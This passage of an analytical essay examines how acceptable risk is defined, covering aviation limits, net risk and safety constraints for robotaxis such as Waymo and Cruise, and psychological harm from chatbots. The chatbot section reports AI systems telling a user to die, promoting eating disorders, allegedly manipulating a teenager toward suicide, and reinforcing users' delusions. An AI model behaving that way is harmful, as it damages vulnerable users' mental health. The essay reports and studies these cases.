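No fixed ratio defines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Aven, in *Risk analysis and management*, lists among his "myths about risk" the beliefs that cost-benefit analysis can verify that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable and that acceptance criteria help to achieve a high standard of safety. Such criteria can fail because a company may stop looking for improvements once it has met the limit. The British rule guards against this in the middle region, where meeting the upper limit is not enough.

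The limits also differ from expected loss in that they apply to each person's risk rather than the total. Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots, each with a 0.0001 chance per year of killing someone. The expected number of deaths is 0.005 a year, however many people work there. If one worker is alone with all the robots, that worker's risk is 1 in 200 a year, five times the upper limit. If 50 workers share the exposure equally, each has a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which may be tolerable.

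Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States require any system failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. They derived the figure from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million flight hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. Manufacturers cannot confirm such a low rate with test flights, because that would take three billion hours without a failure, so they argue from the design instead. The rules separately forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

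Aviation regulators set a limit on total risk and divide it up, which keeps many small risks from adding up to a large one. Koopman and Widen report that carmakers tend instead to check each hazard separately and treat the whole vehicle as safe if none poses an unreasonable risk. A car with 1,000 hazards, each with a one in a million chance of killing someone in a year, could pass that check even though the hazards together would cause an expected 0.001 deaths a year. For this reason, UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks.

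Ordinary road traffic has rarely had a preset risk limit. *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021) contrasts roads with aviation, railways and workplaces, where such limits exist. It attributes the difference to a habit of seeing road users as active participants who accept the current risk, and argues that in most cases they are passive victims of the safety measures others have chosen. This description fits a robotaxi passenger better than it fits any driver.

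### "Safe" in the law on automated driving

Nolte and colleagues examined how UN, EU, British and German rules for approving automated vehicles use the word "safety". None of the rules explicitly defines safety or risk, so the researchers inferred the meaning from context.

| Rules | Notion of safety | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Relative | A competently and carefully driven manual vehicle |
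| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Relative | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
| German implementing regulation (AFGBV) | Relative in some passages, absolute in others | No danger at all, no more than usual in local traffic, or less than with human drivers |

The German regulation requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Read literally, this prohibits automated vehicles, since nobody can rule out every hazard of a moving car. Another passage allows vehicles that do not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk of local traffic, and an annex calls for test cases showing that the vehicles are safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore fail the first requirement, pass the second and fail the third.

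A German court would probably not read the first passage literally, because the same regulation sets out how to obtain a permit. But Nolte and colleagues object that a manufacturer may have to go to court to find out. Until then, its engineers can't tell how much safety they may trade for mobility, and they have to trade some, because a car that avoids every risk can't transport anyone. The reviewers attribute part of the problem to different professional habits. Engineers expect some risk to remain, whereas German legal writing counts even theoretically possible but practically unlikely harm as a risk. German also uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security.

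The relative benchmarks differ too. "Careful and competent" drivers are not drunk or asleep, so they crash less often than the average driver. A company that shows only that its cars are safer than the average driver has not yet shown that they meet the British or the UN standard.

Members of the public who hear that a car is "safe" may not have any of these benchmarks in mind. Some may take the word as a promise of zero risk. Sandman describes how, after an accident, such people protest that the company had said it was safe, and the company explains too late that there is no such thing as zero risk. He advises officials who are asked "Is it safe?" to answer no, wait for the surprised reaction, and then discuss how safe it is. A robotaxi company would find this advice hard to follow if its competitors all answered yes. Sandman also warns against saying "acceptably safe" because, he argues,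 nobody can decide for someone else what is acceptable. The British Act uses nearly the same phrase, but it makes a government minister responsible for setting the standard, so people who disagree know whom to challenge.

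## Net risk and safety constraints

Under the British and UN rules, the test is whether an automated car is at least as safe as a good human driver. A regulator could compare the two one behaviour at a time, or compare their net risk, which is the total of all expected harms. Comparing net risk allows fewer deaths in one place to offset more deaths in another.

In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving held that licensing automated cars is justified only if they promise less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Engineers now call this condition positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that the German car industry has treated it as the main test of acceptable safety ever since. They accept that the condition is necessary but deny that it is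 sufficient.

Koopman and Widen also argue that comparisons with human drivers depend on the roads and cars chosen. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, so a company could look safer than average just by choosing its roads. Newer cars can have a similar effect. Suppose that over some distance the ordinary mix of old and new cars causes 100 deaths, while new cars with automatic emergency braking would cause 80 with a person driving and 90 with the computer driving. The company can claim a 10 percent improvement, although its computer causes 10 more deaths than a person driving the same cars would. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of the brakes offsets the harm from the computer's mistakes. They cite an estimate by Noah Goodall that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11 percent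 more often with it on than with it off.

### The robotaxi record

The best case for judging by net risk comes from Waymo's fleet. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes serious enough that a driver would normally report them to the police. Waymo had 64 in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. If we treat the human rate as exact, chance variation in Waymo's 64 crashes gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent for the reduction.

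The results differ by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 percent in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, drivers would have about two crashes in that distance on average.

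Waymo publishes its own comparison by type of crash. The figures below cover crashes with any injury over 170.7 million miles through December 2025. The intervals again don't include uncertainty in the human figure.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 | 92% (82–98%) |
| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 | 85% (69–94%) |
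| With a motorcyclist | 31 | 6 | 81% (58–93%) |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 | 96% (93–98%) |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 102 | 57 | 44% (28–58%) |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault, which meets one of Koopman and Widen's demands. They want a company to beat human drivers both on crashes that are its fault and on all crashes. As an example, they imagine a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because it brakes without visible reason, while the company blames the other driver every time. Waymo's cars do not fit this example, since in the IIHS study other vehicles ran into them from behind 40 percent less often than into human-driven cars. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

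Insurance claims help to address the worry about risk subsidy. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than for people driving the latest cars with modern driver assistance. Property damage claims were 88 and 86 percent lower, respectively, so newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

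Other differences may explain more. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, against 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In addition, many robotaxis have nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from every American operator of driverless cars and found that about half of the driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among the more serious crashes, 28 percent of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66 percent of the human ones. Among robotaxis with passengers, the figure rose to 44 percent, so empty seats account for about 42 percent of the gap. Because an empty car injures fewer people but also transports nobody, injuries per passenger trip might be a fairer measure than injuries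 per mile.

Jang could include every operator because the method compares the shares of different crash types and doesn't need mileage, which few companies publish. Without mileage, it can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often. A crash type can make up a larger share of crashes even when its rate is lower. Among the crash types that Waymo lists, front-to-rear collisions make up about 16 percent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and about half of Waymo's own. Waymo's rate of these collisions is still 44 percent lower than expected from human drivers, and their share is larger because the rates of the other types are lower by even more.

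These weaknesses would have to be very large to reverse an 80 or 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. The evidence is strong that Waymo has a positive risk balance on injuries in the places where it drives.

### Half the deaths, twice the pedestrians

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen argue that a system could reduce total deaths and still not be acceptably safe. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths overall but double the deaths of pedestrians. If 1,000 people a year died on the roads before, 200 of them pedestrians, 500 would die with the automated cars, 400 of them pedestrians.

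| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 200 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

The most obvious complaint is that automated vehicles move risk onto people who gain nothing from them. A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of these vehicles shares this view and holds that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls.

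How much risk the cars shift from some people to others depends on who the pedestrians are. Suppose the country has 10 million people who all walk equally often, and 1 million of them never travel by car. The yearly risk of death for those 1 million doubles, from 2 to 4 in 100,000. For the other 9 million, the risk of dying on foot also doubles, but the risk of dying in a vehicle falls so far that their total drops from about 11 to 5 in 100,000. Each year, 20 more people die among those who never travel by car, and 520 fewer die among the rest. A defender of net risk can say that "pedestrian" mostly describes what people are doing at the time, and that nearly everyone is safer. But the complaint still applies to the 1 million. The defender has to say that 520 fewer deaths among others justify 20 extra deaths among them, and many people would refuse to say that without at least offering the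 1 million something in return.

A different objection rests on the duty of care. Koopman and Widen point out that courts judge a driver by the case in front of them, so someone who has saved 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". If the 400 pedestrians die because the cars run red lights, each of them has been wronged, whatever the cars do for others. A defender of net risk can accept all of this and still deny that it settles whether to license the cars, just as a court can make a hospital pay for a botched operation without closing the hospital.

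Koopman and Widen also object to cars that break the law. Tesla once programmed its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour when the way seemed clear, and had to recall the software. Even if a study showed that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions, Koopman and Widen would still call the risk unreasonable, and they tell manufacturers who dislike a traffic law to lobby to change it. That is good advice, but it is a reason to obey the law, and a car whose rolling stops saved lives would be better described as illegal than unsafe.

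All these objections are most persuasive when the company could have prevented the deaths at a reasonable cost. In that case, net risk also supports preventing them, because a car that kills 200 pedestrians and 100 other people has a lower net risk than one that kills 400 pedestrians and 100 other people. The two sides disagree only if the choice is between these cars as they are and no automated cars at all.

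Waymo reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians through June 2026, compared with 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall, so the current figures show nothing like the hypothetical. The comparison does not separate out children, road workers or people in wheelchairs, and even if it did, there are too few pedestrian crashes to show much about these groups.

### Incidents with few injuries

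The incidents that first turned many San Franciscans against robotaxis hardly affect an injury rate. By August 2023 the city's fire department had logged 74 cases in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for example by stopping in front of fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had harmed a person. Eleven took place near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen see a possible pattern of unfair exposure here, but they also note that the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places for emergency calls in the country. Without knowing the district's share of the city's emergency calls, one can't tell whether 11 of the 74 cases is disproportionate.

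Expected loss can account for the 74 cases, since a delayed ambulance has some chance of causing a death. If that chance was 1 in 1,000 each time, the expected loss is 0.074 deaths. Koopman and Widen put the rate for American drivers at one death per 74 million miles, so 0.074 deaths is about what those drivers cause in 5.5 million miles. At the time, robotaxi companies were claiming only one to three million miles each. On that assumption, blocked fire engines could have made up a large part of the fleets' net risk while adding nothing to the crash count. But the 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and Koopman and Widen doubt that a car company could ever analyse all its effects on a city. They prefer to give the car a rule, such as leaving the travel lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, regardless of the collision risk the software calculates.

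In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her. It stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over to the side of the road with her underneath. In an injury rate, this counts as one serious injury in a crash that another driver began. But the crash also showed that the software, which ran on every car in the fleet, could move a car after losing track of a person it had just hit.

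This distinction matters for a common defence of robotaxis. In July 2026 Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway-safety offices, said that people should judge the vehicles by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident, Smart Cities Dive reports. He is right about rates, because one event is almost no evidence of how often such events occur, but it can be enough to reveal a fault in the design.

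Some incidents involve many cars at once. In 2023 a line of Cruise cars stopped in one San Francisco neighbourhood, and the company blamed a concert elsewhere for overloading the mobile network. Koopman and Widen warned soon afterwards that a power cut affecting traffic signals could disable hundreds of cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road before the company suspended its service. That month Waymo also recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. Earlier in 2025 it had recalled about 1,200 cars whose software could steer them into gates and chains.

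The school bus case shows why a regulator might want more than a low average injury rate. A car that passes a stopped bus when no child is crossing does no harm, so it doesn't change the injury rate. Passing the bus has an expected harm above zero, but crash records don't show how much. The regulator can still ban the behaviour and check whether it has stopped.

### Acceptable safety as a set of constraints

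To make room for such cases, Koopman and Widen propose new definitions for safety standards.

| Term | Proposed meaning | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An adverse outcome, including harm to society, property, animals and the environment as well as people | Blocking a fire engine counts, and so does a loss that is someone else's fault |
| Risk | The probability of a loss or a pattern of losses, combined with how much its consequences matter to those affected | A pattern can matter more than the sum of its cases |
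| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholders require, on risk or on some other aspect of the system | The limit need not concern risk at all |
| Acceptable | Meets all the safety constraints, as a safety case shows | Low net risk alone is not enough |

They would also avoid the word "safe" on its own and speak of "acceptable safety". The dragging of the pedestrian and the incidents involving school buses and fire engines would all count as failures under these definitions, even in a fleet with an excellent crash rate. The definitions would apply for as long as the car is in use and in any conditions it meets, because no driver is there to notice when the weather becomes too bad for it.

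The weak point in Koopman and Widen's proposal is the word "stakeholders". They take away some of the freedom that UL 4600 gives developers to define "safe", but they don't say who may set a constraint instead or what happens when two groups demand opposite things. For example, fire crews may want a robotaxi that can't handle a situation to get out of the way, while pedestrians may want it to stay where it is. Their definition of risk also combines how likely a loss is with how much people mind it, so two assessors could agree on every fact and still report different risks.

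### Deriving constraints from a control loop

Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method engineers have for finding safety constraints before an accident reveals them. She treats an accident as a failure to keep a system's behaviour within limits, which can happen even when every part works as specified. The following example applies STPA to the function that went wrong in the Cruise crash, the robotaxi's command to pull over after it has stopped.

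1. *Losses.* The analyst lists what people want to prevent. Here it is death or injury, and delay to emergency services.
2. *Hazards.* The analyst asks which states of the car could lead to those losses. It might move while a person is under it or touching it, or stand in a lane that a fire engine needs.
3. *Constraints.* Each hazard, turned around, becomes a limit. The car must not move while a person may be in contact with it, and it must clear a lane that a fire engine needs.
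4. *Control structure.* The analyst draws who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The driving software commands the motor, brakes and steering, the sensors report to the software, and remote staff watch the video and can intervene.
5. *Unsafe control actions.* For each command, the analyst works through four ways in which it could cause a hazard.
6. *Causes.* The analyst asks why the software or the staff might act in each of those ways.

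For the command to pull over, the fifth step gives a table like this.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software gives it | A pedestrian is under the car |
| The software does not give it | A fire engine is waiting behind the car |
| The software gives it too early or too late | The car moves off before remote staff have seen the video |
| The manoeuvre ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops halfway across a lane, or keeps going after something catches underneath |

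In the first row, the most likely cause is that the software wrongly classifies the pedestrian as gone. It may drop people from its model of the street once the sensors stop detecting them, and the car may have no sensor covering the space underneath it. Either problem leads to a requirement, which could be that after any contact with a person, the car stays still until a sensor or a remote worker has located that person.

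The analyst can take all of these steps without estimating a probability. They don't have to know how often one car throws a pedestrian in front of another to conclude that the car must not move with someone underneath. A team that had asked when pulling over is dangerous could have found this hazard without foreseeing the crash, which Cruise tried to present as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen.

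STPA alone does not rank the causes it finds or show how much risk remains. A real analysis can produce hundreds of causes, and a team that can't fix them all before release has to decide which matter most. To do that, it has to go back to considering severity and usually likelihood. The constraints can also conflict. If a pedestrian may be under the car and a fire engine is waiting behind it, the car can't both stay still and clear the way, so someone has to decide in advance which constraint takes priority.

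### What a constraint can cost

The main objection to constraints is that they can increase total deaths. Suppose the maker of the cars that kill 400 pedestrians can reduce that number only by making the cars brake so sharply that more occupants die. The regulator sets a limit on pedestrian deaths, and the maker chooses the design with the fewest total deaths among those that meet the limit.

| Limit on pedestrian deaths | Pedestrians killed | Others killed | Total |
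|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 300 | 300 | 250 | 550 |
| 200 | 200 | 550 | 750 |

A rule that pedestrian deaths must not rise above the old 200 leads to 250 more deaths a year overall than having no limit. Every limit in the table also implies a weight for pedestrian deaths relative to other deaths, whether or not the regulator works it out. Setting a limit of 300 saves 100 pedestrians but leads to 150 more deaths among other people, or 1.5 for each pedestrian saved. Lowering the limit to 200 saves another 100 pedestrians but leads to 300 more deaths among other people, or 3 for each pedestrian saved. A regulator who insists on 200 has in effect decided that a pedestrian's death is at least three times as bad as a passenger's. Few regulators would defend that weight in public, but an analyst who minimises a weighted sum of deaths would at least have to state it.

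Delay can also cause deaths. If the regulator bans the first design for two years while the maker looks for a better one, and human drivers go on killing 1,000 people a year, the ban leads to 1,000 deaths that the first design would have prevented. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument in general form in 2017, warning against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars once there are cars somewhat safer than human drivers.

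Koopman and Widen concede that a constraint can reduce the benefits of a system and possibly even its net safety. One of their own examples has that effect. They suggest that a car facing an unavoidable crash should never steer into someone who was not already in danger, so it would hit a tree with several people on board sooner than swerve into one pedestrian. They defend the rule as simple and workable while people disagree about what the best outcome would be. (Formal rules for sharing out harm are a separate subject.)

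Koopman and Widen respond to the charge of ignoring lives by saying that net risk can be one of the constraints. They list positive risk balance and limits on net risk among the possible safety constraints, along with limits on single risks and on exposure to particular patterns of risk. A fleet that killed more people than human drivers do would then fail, however well it met the other constraints. This keeps total deaths in the evaluation, but it doesn't save the 250 lives in the table, because all three designs kill fewer than 1,000 people and so have a positive risk balance. If the limit stays at 200, someone has to argue that protecting pedestrians is worth those lives. Otherwise, the limit has to be loosened.

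Constraints are easier to defend when they have few drawbacks. Teaching a car to stop for school buses takes engineering time and adds a few seconds per trip, and it seems unlikely to endanger anyone. Constraints are also useful when nobody yet knows the net risk. When Koopman and Widen were writing, no robotaxi company had driven nearly far enough to measure its death rate, so any claim of a positive risk balance on deaths was only a forecast. A regulator could still check on the first day of service whether the cars stopped at stop signs. This argument is weaker for Waymo now that it has driven 270 million miles, but it applies fully to a company that has just begun or that doesn't publish its mileage.

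## Harm in cognitive terms

A robotaxi that stops a few centimetres from a pedestrian adds nothing to a count of deaths and injuries, even if the pedestrian sleeps badly for a month. People who want safety assessments to take account of the mind have made two proposals. One is to count the pedestrian's distress as a loss, alongside broken bones. The other is to measure every loss by how people judge it, so that a death caused by a robotaxi would count for more than a death from falling off a ladder if people find robotaxis more frightening.

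Harm to a person's mind can differ sharply from the risk that person perceives. Someone whom a chatbot has talked into a delusion is seriously harmed but may see no danger in it. Voters may judge a distant reactor very risky without feeling any distress about it.

### Psychological harm as a loss

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) at the University of York argue in *Risk of What?* that safety assessments should include distress. They trace the focus on physical harm to the 1950s through the 1980s, when safety engineering spread through industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Systems in those industries followed fixed rules, did one job and could do little harm that wasn't physical, so engineers missed little by counting only physical harm. Physical harm was also easy to measure, and nobody disputed that it was bad. Engineers did study the mind, but mostly as a cause of accidents,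 as when a cluttered cockpit display overloads a pilot.

Chatbots can harm people through what they say. Fearnley and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which answered a question about American households with a tirade that ended by asking the user to die. They also cite a test in which popular chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 percent of prompts on the subject. In a 2024 lawsuit, a mother alleged that a Character.ai chatbot had manipulated her 14-year-old son into suicide, a claim the company denied. Workplace systems can do harm too. Researchers warned that Dora, an automated assistant that holds routine telephone consultations for Britain's health service, might make clinicians burn out sooner by leaving them with only the difficult cases. These examples show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is.

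Fearnley and colleagues find a precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which regulates social media and defines harm as "physical or psychological". They would limit harm to these two kinds and leave out harms to institutions and whole communities, which they consider too diffuse for the methods safety engineers have.

Fearnley and Habli (2025) later gave a more careful history in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. Conventional safety already covered severe psychological injury such as trauma, so the new step is to count milder suffering. They call this "vertical creep", after the psychologist Nick Haslam's account of how concepts of harm expand to cover less serious cases. They take no position on whether it is progress. A wider concept makes developers state which harms they have considered, but grouping severe cases with everyday upsets can make the severe ones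 look trivial.

### A low threshold for harm

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They set the threshold low enough to include passing frustration as well as mental illness, because requiring a diagnosis would exclude much of the distress users experience. Safety depends on whether the risk of harm is acceptable, so a chatbot that annoys one user in 20 causes psychological harm but may still be safe.

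This separation prevents an absurd result, but the evaluation then depends entirely on the test of acceptable risk, and Fearnley and colleagues don't say how much distress is acceptable. The definition also counts distress caused by a correct answer. A medical chatbot that rightly tells a user to have a lump examined this week will frighten them, while one that wrongly tells them to ignore it will not. An assessor can correct for this only by asking what would have happened to the user without that advice.

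A definition based on distress can also miss serious cases. Users rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude more favourably when those conversations could undermine their judgment, according to Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*. A user who enjoys a delusion isn't yet suffering. The psychologist Amanda Heath's proposed definition, "a sustained drop in stable functioning, negatively impacting wellbeing", handles such cases better. Osman (2025), in *Laws are introduced globally to reduce ‘psychological harm’ online*, recommends it because an assessor can grade severity by recovery time, as with a physical injury. Heath's definition would exclude the annoyed user and include the deluded one once they stop coping with daily life. It would also exclude a terrifying hour that has no lasting effect, which Fearnley and colleagues would count as harm.

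Psychological harm is harder to measure than to define. Osman reports that researchers have 17 tools for measuring psychological harm from cyberbullying alone, and that the tools don't agree. Heath herself, in *Commentary on ‘psychological harm’*, thinks that one can measure how susceptible people are but that a measure of the harm itself may not be worth developing. Zeelenberg and Kogler (2025), in *A note on psychological harm as a policy instrument*, call prevention virtually impossible because nobody can predict what will harm another person's mind. That seems too strong, since engineers reduce the number of pedestrians hit by cars without predicting which ones will be hit. They need a rate for the group, not a forecast for each member.

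### A bow-tie diagram for toxic output

Fearnley and colleagues draw a bow-tie diagram for a chatbot that produces toxic output, to show that existing methods can handle psychological harm. A bow-tie diagram is a standard tool that sets out the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other.

1. The analyst chooses the unwanted event, here the toxic output, and puts it in the centre as the knot of the bow-tie.
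2. On the left, the analyst lists causes. One is that the developer doesn't monitor the system closely enough.
3. Between the causes and the knot go preventive controls, which should stop the event from happening. An example is more adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke toxic replies before release.
4. On the right, the analyst lists consequences, which here are minor and major psychological harm.
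5. Between the knot and the consequences go reactive controls, which limit the damage afterwards. The example is a cap on how much a user can interact with the chatbot.
6. More detailed versions add escalation factors, the conditions under which a control would fail, and further controls against those.

The diagram contains no probabilities, but an analyst can add them. Suppose a chatbot gives ten toxic replies a day, one in five reaches a vulnerable user, and the cap cuts off half of those conversations before serious harm. The expected number of serious harms is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one a day. This calculation assumes that the cap works as well after a toxic reply as at other times. If the software tightens the cap only when a filter detects trouble, and the same filter missed the toxic reply, the cap prevents none of these harms and the expected number is two a day.

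Recent tests of another reactive control, alerts to parents, suggest that such failures matter. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, set up more than a dozen accounts on ChatGPT's version for teenagers and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that parents often received alerts late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours and that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, the control can be missing for hours, and an analyst would enter this delay in the diagram as an escalation factor.

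Bow-tie diagrams suit toxic replies because each reply happens at a definite moment. Dependence on a chatbot builds up over months of conversations, each of which may be harmless, so the analyst has no obvious event to put at the centre of the diagram.

### How many users show signs of crisis

Developers have begun to publish rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show certain signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, instead used software to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude.

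| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
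| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations with evidence that the user's view of reality was distorted | 0.048% |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations with evidence that the user's actions were distorted | 0.018% |

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the earlier rates still held, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning. One can't add the categories together because some users appear in more than one.

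The two sets of rates also can't show whether ChatGPT or Claude is more dangerous, because ChatGPT's count people over a week and Claude's count single conversations, and a person in crisis may have dozens of conversations. OpenAI's own figure for suicidal thoughts is 0.15 percent of users but 0.05 percent of messages, even though the message count also includes implicit signs. An August 2026 study summarised by epocrates recommends that developers report three groups separately: people in crisis, people asking clinical questions, and people who just want to talk about their feelings or relationships.

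Readers can also mistake potential harm for actual harm. One in 1,300 Claude conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, but Futurism reported that this many "led to" it. About one in 2,100 had evidence of actual distortion, and that evidence covers only what users typed, not what happened to them afterwards.

When signs are this rare, small detection errors have a large effect on the estimated rate. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test catches 99 percent of the sick and wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy, then among a million people it flags 99 who are sick and about 10,000 who are healthy. Similarly, if OpenAI's software wrongly flagged only 0.05 percent of users, most of the 0.07 percent it flagged for signs of psychosis or mania would be false alarms. The software could also miss people who hide their symptoms,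 so the true rate may be higher or lower.

### Did the chatbot cause it?

A user's crisis may have begun before they opened the app. Osman recommends using forensic psychologists' test of whether the person would have suffered as much without the event. To apply this test to a whole population, an assessor needs a baseline rate.

*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that 18.1 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023. A researcher who found depression in 200 of 1,000 teenage chatbot users should compare that number with the 181 expected anyway. The excess of 19 could easily be chance. Even a larger excess would not show that chatbots cause depression, since depressed teenagers may turn to chatbots because they can't get a therapist.

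OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning could also arise if ChatGPT had no effect on such planning. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If the same share of ChatGPT's users made a plan, and each of them mentioned it to the chatbot in five or six different weeks of the year, about 0.15 percent of users would do so in an average week. The figure measures how many vulnerable people the chatbot's replies could affect, though this calculation doesn't show that those replies are harmless.

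Clinical records give more direct evidence about cause. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* reports that one of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, concluded that long use appears to help consolidate delusions. The article adds that chatbots relieved loneliness in "only 32 out of 54,000 patients". That comparison is misleading because most of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot, and a doctor would have noted the effect only if it came up. For the same reason, the records don't show what share of chatbot users were harmed. Psychiatrists still disagree about whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone with no earlier vulnerability.

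In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and with different instructions about what to discuss. Participants who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. However, participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. The effects of the assigned conditions were small and mixed. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is worse than having none.

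Trials of this size also can't detect rare crises. If 0.1 percent of people would have a crisis during the trial anyway and the chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Among 981 people, they should expect about one case. So trials report loneliness scores, and most of what we know about psychosis and suicide comes from case reports and company data.

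Models also change faster than researchers can study them. The lawsuits and deaths in the news mostly involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says its newer models follow its policies in about 99 percent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. If real conversations went the same way and each of the 1.35 million users with signs of suicidal planning received one crucial reply a week, the number of those replies that broke the policies would fall from 189,000 a week to 13,500. That is a large improvement, but it rests on the company's own tests. The replies are also hard to judge, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

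### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that points out such growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

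All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result. But the study compared results over time and had no control group of doctors who never saw the software. The clinics also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, and busier doctors may miss more.

If the drop is real, the harm it does depends on how often the software is available. Suppose doctors find growths in 30 percent of patients with the software, and in 22.4 percent without it once they have come to rely on it. A clinic does better than the original 28.4 percent only if the software runs in more than 79 percent of examinations.

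This kind of loss fits poorly into the York definition. Fearnley and colleagues mention "cognitive atrophy" among the harms to investigate, but a doctor who misses more growths may not feel any distress. The patients bear the harm, which is physical, so an assessor can count the lost skill as a cause of missed cancers without a psychological category. The category matters more when the person who loses the ability also suffers from the loss, as with a student who can no longer write without help.

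### Dread and unfamiliarity

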